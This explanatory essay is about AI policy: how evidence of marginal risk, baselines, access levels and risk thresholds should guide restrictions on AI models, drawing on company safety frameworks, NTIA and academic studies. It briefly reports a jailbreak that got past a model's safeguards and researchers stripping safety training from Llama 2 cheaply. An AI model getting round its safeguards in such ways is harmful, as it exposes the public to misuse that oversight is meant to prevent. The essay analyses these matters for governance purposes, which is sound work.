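# Using evidence of increased risk to decide which AI capabilities and access levels to restrict

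## What a restriction decides and what evidence must show

A restriction on AI is a rule or order that limits who may use an AI model or one of its abilities, in what form, or whether its developer may release it. Governments impose some restrictions through laws and orders, and companies impose others on their own products, often through published safety policies that work as if-then commitments, under which the company applies stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Nearly all of these policies cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The same abilities also have legitimate uses. A model that can find a weak point in a hospital's network helps both the people who maintain the network and anyone who wants to break in. Every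 restriction therefore burdens legitimate users, who can fairly ask what evidence supports it.

### Capabilities and access levels

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it. An access level is how people reach the model, including the safeguards that apply to them. The same model can be offered at different access levels, so a restriction can block one capability and leave the rest available. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and hand them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. More than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered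 the handover, so most public users had in effect the same model as the vetted ones. But the public version made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, in tests that did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

Four access levels cover most of the choices open to a developer or a government.

| Access level | Who can reach the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Monitor all use, change the model, shut it down |
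| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Log use, adjust safeguards for each group, cancel an account |
| Public hosted access | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface | Log and filter requests, update safeguards for everyone at once, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's trained parameters | Publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one |

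Internal use still carries some risk, because someone could steal the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. It also warned that stolen weights would pose much the same dangers as openly released ones, and that the stolen model might be more capable.

Vetted access depends on the weights staying on machines that the developer controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes in which approved cyber defenders and life scientists use a hosted model, and the company by default keeps their traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. Vetting is a much weaker safeguard when users can download the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online within about a week of the first applications.

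A developer can fix a mistake in a public hosted model after release. In June 2026, a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) led the United States to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back by 1 July and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

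Once model weights are in circulation, nobody can reliably withdraw or update every copy. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. People who already run the model may ignore an update, and they can remove the model's safeguards. Open weights also have benefits, because they let poorer laboratories study and adapt advanced models and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a staged release, in which the developer offers hosted or structured access first and publishes weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period.

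*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) was an early attempt to rate access levels, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It replaced the usual split between open and closed models with seven levels. A working group rated the risk of malicious use as low for models that are fully closed or described in a published paper, low to medium for those open to queries, medium for those open to deeper research access, medium to high for those downloadable on application or by anyone, and high for those that are fully open. The top rating was based partly on the fact that researchers had removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. The ratings are judgements drawn from interviews, a survey and existing research, and the distance between levels was not measured. The scale also left out the timing of a release and every limit on distribution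 other than gated downloads, which matter a good deal when a rule must specify whom it applies to and until when.

### From hazard to added risk

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A hazard such as a hot surface injures nobody until someone comes within reach of it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) explains that the machine-safety standard ISO 12100 treats this exposure separately from the hazard. For an AI model, the dangerous capability is the hazard, and the access level largely determines the exposure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that company policies mostly set their thresholds on capabilities, which are only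 the source of risk. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people would try to do harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow.

Suppose a hardware shop plans to lend out long ladders. The hazard is that a burglar could use one to reach an upstairs window. The risk depends on how many burglars would borrow one and what they would take. Lending only to registered roofers lowers the risk, even though the ladders can still reach an upstairs window.

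To judge the scheme, the town needs a baseline, which is the situation it compares the scheme with. Suppose nine out of ten volunteers can reach an upstairs window with the shop's ladder, and one in ten can without a ladder. The difference of 80 percentage points is the uplift, the measured improvement in what people can do with the tool. The marginal risk is the extra burglary the scheme would cause over a year. If the town has few burglars, the marginal risk can be small even when the uplift is large. The same ladder gives almost no uplift if the baseline is a town where half the gardens already have a ladder in an unlocked shed.

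AI developers and researchers also choose different baselines. Anthropic asks whether a model gives malicious actors help they could not get from other sources, such as search engines. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes existing models and other technologies in the baseline. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice can matter. Zhang reports that before its release in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models on questions about hands-on biology and troubleshooting, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. That is a lot of help compared with a world without AI, but much less compared with the models anyone could already download. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new capability in biology.

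*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives. Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a large total increase in risk, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases.

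A risk figure also needs a time period and a unit. If one conversation in ten million leads to harm, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but a service with a billion conversations a year would have about a hundred harmful ones. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces some disagreements about whether a system is high-risk to people assessing the probability of different events.

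### What the evidence is for

Decision-makers need evidence to decide whether to restrict at all, and to work out what to restrict, for whom and until when. To justify a restriction, they need reason to think that a model adds enough risk over a stated baseline to outweigh what legitimate users would lose. To design one, they need more detailed evidence. For example, a trial in which a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work may well justify some limit, but it does not show whether a public service with good classifiers would be safe enough or whether only vetted biologists should have the model.

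Ignoring that detail leads to restrictions that are too loose or too strict. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the first error as giving unrestricted access to every new capability, and the second as using concern about the most advanced systems to justify locking down harmless ones. The right decision can also differ by access level for the same model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that a model may be unacceptable as open weights or a public service but acceptable under strong controls that limit access to vetted or internal users.

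It is hard to decide when a restriction should end. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Zhang notes that in the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If Krueger is right, a restriction that lasts "until the model is proved safe" will never end. The restriction instead needs an end condition that a test or observation can show has been met, such as a measured uplift below a set figure or a safeguard that withstands a specified attack.

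### Turning caution into a rule

"Be careful with AI and biology" is sound advice, but it is too vague for a developer to know what to withhold or for any finding to contradict it. A restriction with the same aim might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative.

> This restriction applies if science undergraduates without laboratory training complete at least ten percentage points more of a set of virology tasks, using harmless stand-ins, with the model than a matched group does with web search and the AI models public on 1 January. The developer shall then block help with such tasks in its public service and shall not release the model's weights. Staff of licensed laboratories may apply for access. The restriction ends after twelve months unless a new trial repeats the result. It ends sooner for the public service if independent testers fail to get past the safeguards in a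 test agreed in advance.

**The capability** is practical help with virology, not biology as a whole. A critic can check whether a lack of that help is what keeps a would-be attacker from obtaining a weapon, or whether getting materials is harder. Murray and colleagues point out that modeling the whole path to harm can reveal the bottleneck, and so the ability that a safeguard should target. A critic can also count the harmless questions that the restriction blocks.

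**The actors of concern** are people with some scientific education and no laboratory training. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about actors unstated, and proposes six attributes for describing an adversary: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Naming the actor lets critics check whether the trial's volunteers resemble the people the rule is meant to stop. A trial with undergraduates, for example, would be poor evidence about a state weapons programme.

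The restriction covers two **access levels**, public hosted use and open weights, with an exception for licensed laboratories. A critic can ask whether a milder limit, such as classifiers on the hosted service instead of a full block, would achieve as much, and whether genuine researchers get through the application process.

The trigger is a ten-point difference in a controlled trial. Other researchers can repeat the trial and challenge its baseline. The baseline's fixed date matters because, if it moved forward with each competitor's release, the overall level of help could rise gradually without ever triggering the rule. The ten-point figure is open to dispute. Murray and colleagues cite work that estimates how much more likely an epidemic would become if the share of undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza rose by ten points. They also prefer numbers to words such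 as "significantly" because numbers let reviewers see when a risk model is wrong, for example when it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals barely move.

**The conditions for lifting the rule** let critics check whether the reasons for the restriction still hold. They also require anyone who wants to keep the restriction to justify renewing it.

Anthropic's biology safeguards of June 2026 had some of these parts. The launch announcement named well-resourced malicious actors as a concern. It cited a test in which Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It said that most biology and chemistry requests on the public service would go to the weaker model "for the time being", and promised a vetted access route for some biomedical researchers. It did not say what result would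 lead Anthropic to narrow the block. The company narrowed it on 7 August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Outsiders had no published criterion for judging whether the change came too early or too late.

### Three positions on how much evidence is enough

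People who accept all these definitions still disagree about when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an evidence dilemma, in which officials may write useless rules if they act before the science is strong but may let serious harm through if they wait.

One position is to restrict a capability or access level only after evidence shows that it adds risk. Its supporters would keep the virology rule roughly as it stands, with no limit until the trial has shown an effect, because a mistaken restriction takes a useful tool from doctors, researchers and defenders. The drawback is that the damage may happen before the evidence is available.

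Others would treat the trial as one input to a yearly estimate of expected harm, and restrict when that estimate crossed a set level. The estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then sums the results over the ways harm could happen. This lets them count disasters that have never happened, which would have a probability of zero if estimated strictly from past data. But it also makes the decision depend on estimates that few observations can check.

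People who favor restriction before the evidence is complete give most weight to steps that nobody can undo. They would reverse the rule and keep the weights private until the trial produces a reassuring result. This protects against dangers that tests have not yet caught, but it sometimes means withholding a model that would have done no harm.

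## The case for restricting only on demonstrated added risk

Supporters of this position argue that a restriction burdens people from the day it takes effect, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never occur. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think a government needs stronger justification the more its action relies on anticipated harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but require stronger justification when a milder measure would address the same danger.

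One of Kapoor and Narayanan's historical examples is encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can read it. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide, so it imposed export controls, proposed that every product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode shows that a reasonable fear can lead to restrictions on something whose main use turns out to be protective. It does not show how often that happens, and Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which led the United States to accept wider surveillance powers.

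*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes several drawbacks of restricting open weights. Most hosted services would block research that needs a model without safety filters, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic speech. Scientists can't repeat an experiment once a company has retired the hosted model they used. If only a few companies control the best models, those companies alone decide what the models may output.

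Given these costs, supporters want anyone who proposes a restriction to show that the model allows harm beyond what existing tools already allow. A test showing only that a model gives out dangerous information would not meet this standard. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes one such study from MIT as a cautionary tale, because the researchers did not compare the language models with a web search.

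### Six steps, applied to spear phishing

Kapoor and colleagues turned this demand into a six-step framework, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. The example that follows applies it to spear phishing, using illustrative figures. A spear-phishing email is a fraudulent message written for one particular person, often with details about their job or colleagues, to get them to open a harmful attachment or send money.

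The analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. For example, a small criminal gang might download an open-weight model and use it to write personalized emails to company accountants, each with a fake invoice attached.

Next the analyst estimates the risk that already exists, given current defences. Without the model, the gang writes 200 of these emails a week by hand. Email filters stop 90% of them, so 20 arrive. If one accountant in 20 opens the attachment, the gang gets one victim a week.

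The fourth step is to find evidence of marginal risk. With the model, the gang can write 10,000 emails a week. If the filters still stopped 90%, 1,000 would arrive and 50 accountants would open the attachment, 49 more victims a week than before. But filters may work better against mass mailings, because thousands of messages with the same attachment are easier to spot. If they stopped 99.5%, only 50 emails would arrive and the gang would average 2.5 victims a week, 1.5 more than before. Two analysts who agree that the gang can write fifty times as many emails with the model could therefore still differ more than thirtyfold on the marginal risk.

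A decision about open weights also needs a comparison with hosted access. Suppose the gang could get 8,000 emails a week out of a hosted model before the company closed its accounts. With the better filters, those emails would produce two victims a week, so open weights would add only half a victim a week. The company would struggle to refuse individual requests, because a phishing email can read like an ordinary business letter and the gang adds the harmful attachment later. It could still look for accounts that write thousands of similar letters to strangers, but nobody could check for this if the gang ran the model on its own computer. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to check how well a hosted model's safeguards work before assuming it is safer.

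The fifth step is to consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Companies could call a supplier before paying an unfamiliar invoice, and email providers could train better filters, perhaps with the help of open models. If such measures brought the gang back to one victim a week at little cost, the case for restricting the model would be weak. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. In this example, the answer depends heavily on whether filters can keep up with better-written emails.

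Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to rate a 2023 study of spear phishing by the researcher Julian Hazell. They found that it didn't address existing defences, give evidence of marginal risk, or state its uncertainties and assumptions. Applied to the example, the study supports the claim that a gang could write more emails, but it doesn't show how many more people would fall for them. Kapoor and colleagues rated seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. All seven studies appeared in 2023 or earlier, when models were far weaker than they are now.

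The framework sometimes supports restriction. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people made without their consent, and found considerable marginal risk. People could already make such images with editing software, but open models let people without any skill produce them, and users could adapt a model to depict a specific person. News reports had already documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues still did not recommend a general ban on open weights for image models, because capable models were already public and ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. They supported narrower action against models tailored to make these images and against the spread of the images themselves.

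They reached the opposite result for software that finds security flaws automatically. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose, and attackers and defenders had already used automated tools for years. They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions now look weaker. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI might upset that balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

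The framework also has acknowledged gaps. It has no method for weighing marginal risk against the benefits of a release, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of. It also does not settle what to do when evidence is missing. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that research was too thin to characterise the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse, which does not mean that the risk is low. To oppose restriction on the basis of thin research, supporters also need the argument about the downsides of restriction, and that argument is weaker when the possible harm is very large.

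### The US government's decision to monitor open weights

The US government came to a similar conclusion about open weights in 2024. An executive order had asked for a report on their risks and benefits, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, prepared. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights at that time, but also too little evidence to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. The agency argued that a ban would make better evidence harder to gather, because researchers learn about open models by using them.

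Under one proposal, the government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, officials would choose one or more leading indicators, which are signs that tend to appear before the harm does. They would set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. An indicator could be a property of a model, such as its ability to operate other software, or of the world around it, such as how easily people can buy the physical materials for an attack. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would consider intervening, but they would restrict access only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

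The leading indicators let the government act before an open model has hurt anyone. NTIA noted that the best closed models are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later, and it called the lag between them the "policymaking runway". If a closed model shows a dangerous ability and open models usually catch up in, say, nine months, officials have nine months to study the ability, strengthen defences and decide whether to restrict weights. A restriction on weights works best before the first open model has the ability, because nobody can recall every copy once its weights are released.

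NTIA also gave an example of a badly chosen threshold. The executive order defined the models of concern partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Within months, Meta released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. A rule based on size would have covered only the weaker model.

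The plan depends on a government that can carry it out. NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them, and asked for more technical staff and for access to models. If a government waits for evidence of added risk but nobody monitors for it, no threshold can trigger a restriction, so the government has in practice decided against restriction.

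### Resilience as the alternative

A government that does not restrict a capability needs another way to limit the harm. Supporters usually propose resilience, the ability of a society to withstand an attack and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. The essay announces a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose founders describe advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections that would still work if dangerous people had access to those models.

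Such protections apply at later steps toward harm. For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest paying outside experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and small agencies, which now lack the means to defend themselves. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures would also help against an attacker who never used AI. A restriction on models is a single barrier, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could remove it.

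They also argue that restriction gains little time because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability out of public use for longer, they say, a government would have to restrict both open weights and hosted services, and keep doing so with each new generation of models.

This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but it does not show that a delay of months is worthless. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and the November essay also says that slowing change can provide valuable time. The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. A three-month limit on a tool for finding flaws could prevent real damage to a hospital network that can repair its worst flaws in that time, but would mostly postpone the attack on one with no money for repairs.

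Resilience measures can replace a restriction only once they are in place. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, because building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. An official deciding whether to restrict a model this month has to compare the restriction with the defences that hospitals and laboratories have now, not those they could have after years of investment.

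### How the baseline changes the answer

The demonstrated-risk position depends on the choice of baseline. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) suggested comparing open models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. In the phishing example with the better filters, the open model adds 1.5 victims a week compared with a world without AI, and 0.5 compared with a hosted model. Both figures are correct, so supporters of the release can quote the lower one and opponents the higher one.

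Small increases in risk can add up to a large one when each model is compared only with the model before it. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from its predecessor, and ten models in a row each add 5%. All ten pass, but the risk after the tenth is 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times the original level. A developer could also split one large improvement into ten small releases and pass each time.

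Fixing the baseline to a date solves this problem. If the regulator compares each of the same models with the risk before the first release and allows a total increase of 25%, the fourth model passes at 22% and the fifth fails at 28%.

Harms that several developers could each cause are harder to handle. Suppose three companies are building a dangerous kind of system, and each has an 80% chance, independently of the others, of causing a particular disaster. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the total risk is 99.2%. If one company stops, the risk from the other two is still 96%, so each company can truthfully say that its own work adds only 3.2 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to only 9.6 points, even though the companies together create a total risk of 99.2%.

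A marginal-risk estimate should match the decision it informs. If one of three companies is deciding alone whether to stop, the relevant figure is the small amount of risk it adds while the other two continue. A legislature considering a rule for all three needs to know how much risk they add together, because the rule would remove all of that risk.

The effect is strongest when the harm is close to certain. It is also strong for misuse when one model can easily replace another. An attacker who loses access to one of three equally helpful models uses another, so each model seems to add no risk. The effect is much weaker when the harm is unlikely. If each of three companies has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk is about 2.97%, and removing one company lowers it by 0.98 points, almost exactly a third.

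*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal version of this problem, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, dropping the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without that owner's conduct.

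### When companies measure themselves against competitors

At least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025 include competitor baselines, according to Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit.

| Company | How a competitor's model could affect its safeguards, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
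| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards after confirming that a rival had released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. |
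| Google DeepMind | It could adjust its security if a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | It counted a model as reaching the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model helps beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. |
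| Amazon | It considered how much a model helps beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

In these provisions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described circumstances in which they might relax a safeguard. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead included the comparison, explicitly or by implication, in the test for whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Meta's wording resembles the asbestos mine owners' argument. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is necessary for it, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

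Companies have a serious reason for these clauses. If a rival already offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, a company that keeps strict ones pays for them and annoys its customers while attackers go to the rival. OpenAI's framework notes that a rival's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, and suspect that companies also worry about falling behind, although none of the frameworks mentions that worry.

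Critics object that a clause letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker makes sense only under conditions that are often absent. The company must establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. It would know far less about a competitor's model, whose safeguards may be partly secret.

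Total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions hold and think the third is unlikely to. An attacker who has never heard of a little-known open model, or who lacks the hardware to run it, would benefit if a famous hosted service relaxed its rules. An attacker may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either one alone.

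The reasoning is weakest for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A company that drops its safeguards exposes its own users to that harm, even if another company has already done the same.

Even accurate comparisons could lower standards across the industry. One careless company could set the level for everyone else, or many small reductions could add up, as with the ten releases above. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival keeps it from becoming the least careful company, but the rival still determines how far its standards can fall. European transport regulators instead use comparison to set a minimum. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so a competitor's accidents don't excuse a new railway from meeting that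 standard.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, before February 2026, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and reserved the right to lower them if competitors did less. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and adopts some stronger measures only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections but dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

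Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it does not commit to taking the second set unilaterally. Some readers felt misled by the older promises. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one objected that a promise to delay a model "if needed" did not sound like a promise to delay only if competitors did.

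Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They agree that no company can solve the problem alone, and they see an advantage in dropping a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Under the old clause, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The February policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, when a decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk. It also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them.

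### What a fixed baseline can and cannot fix

Supporters of the demonstrated-risk position can accept most of these criticisms without giving it up if they measure added risk against a fixed baseline. Several companies already do this for some dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For help with novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With any of these baselines, a competitor's release does not change the measured increase in risk.

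OpenAI's 2025 framework compared models with both a fixed baseline and rivals' releases. A model could cross a threshold by helping novices far more than the tools available in 2021 did, but the company could then relax the safeguards if a rival had released a similar model. A fixed baseline does little good if another clause lets the company disregard the result.

Current alternatives still matter because they affect how much a restriction would help. Suppose a new hosted model raises novices' success on a set of dangerous tasks by 32 percentage points over 2023 tools, and a popular open model already raises it by 30. The 32-point increase shows that AI has made the danger much greater, which may justify screening laboratory orders or a rule for all developers. But the two-point difference between the models suggests that closing the hosted model alone would prevent little of that danger.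 A reasonable policy uses the fixed 2023 baseline to decide whether there is a problem, since a comparison with only today's models could hide the growth in danger, and uses the current baseline to predict how much a particular restriction would help.

A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. To compare a model with the tools of 2021, researchers need a control group that works without anything released since, and those volunteers may already have learned from newer tools. Defences also change. If laboratories screen orders much better than in 2021, a model can give novices far more help than the old tools did, even though fewer novices end up with a weapon than before. Researchers would then have to keep the older tools as the comparison, update their account of the defences, and explain which changes they counted.

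## The case for restricting by expected harm

Supporters want society to decide how much harm it will tolerate, and then to restrict any model or access level likely to cause more. Other dangerous industries already have such limits. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and require operators between them to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

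A limit on expected harm applies before anything has gone wrong. A regulator can refuse an aircraft design because its estimated failure rate is too high, without waiting for a crash. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict an AI model that has harmed nobody, provided the estimate of expected harm is good enough.

AI companies' safety policies rarely contain a comparable figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 10% on quantifying its risk tolerance. That framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not specify what probability of such harm the company would accept.

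### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Most company policies instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. These are easier to test against, but they can be too strict if attackers cannot reach the model or if society has strengthened its defences.

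Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Someone, ideally a regulator, sets the risk threshold. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests each new model against it. Suppose a government will accept one extra successful attack on a power grid every 50 years, and analysts estimate that a model able to complete a certain set of hacking tasks would lead to one extra attack every 20 years. A company whose model can complete those tasks must then add safeguards that cut the rate by at least 60%.

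The same paper argues that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions for now. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might therefore have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests, rather than have its release blocked automatically. A company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate.

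Even a limit with this modest role has advantages. Analysts can express cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as deaths per year, so a company is less likely to guard more heavily against a small danger than a large one. And because the limit exists before the test results, a company cannot see a worrying result and then decide the risk is acceptable. It can still bias the estimate to stay under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack.

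Where to set the limit is partly a moral choice, and other industries offer limited guidance. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident with ten deaths and one in a billion for an accident with 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability ten-thousandfold. An expected-harm total treats 1,000 accidents with one death each the same as one accident with 1,000 deaths, so a society that particularly fears catastrophes would need separate limits for them.

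### Building a risk model in six steps

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, analysts need a model of how an ability turns into harm. Murray and colleagues propose building one in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut to a manageable number by asking which are plausible, which have happened before and where AI would help most.
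2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm when it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from incident reports and other records.
4. Pick an indicator of what AI models can do, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. It should be relevant to the scenario, widely accepted by researchers and still too hard for the best models to complete.
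5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses it with the others and then revises it.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, calculates the annual harm, and repeats this many times across all the experts. The result is a spread of possible totals.

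The fifth step, which takes the most work, ties the estimate to test scores, so analysts can look up a new model's estimated risk as soon as they have its results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios. Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, and a language model playing various experts supplied the rest. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

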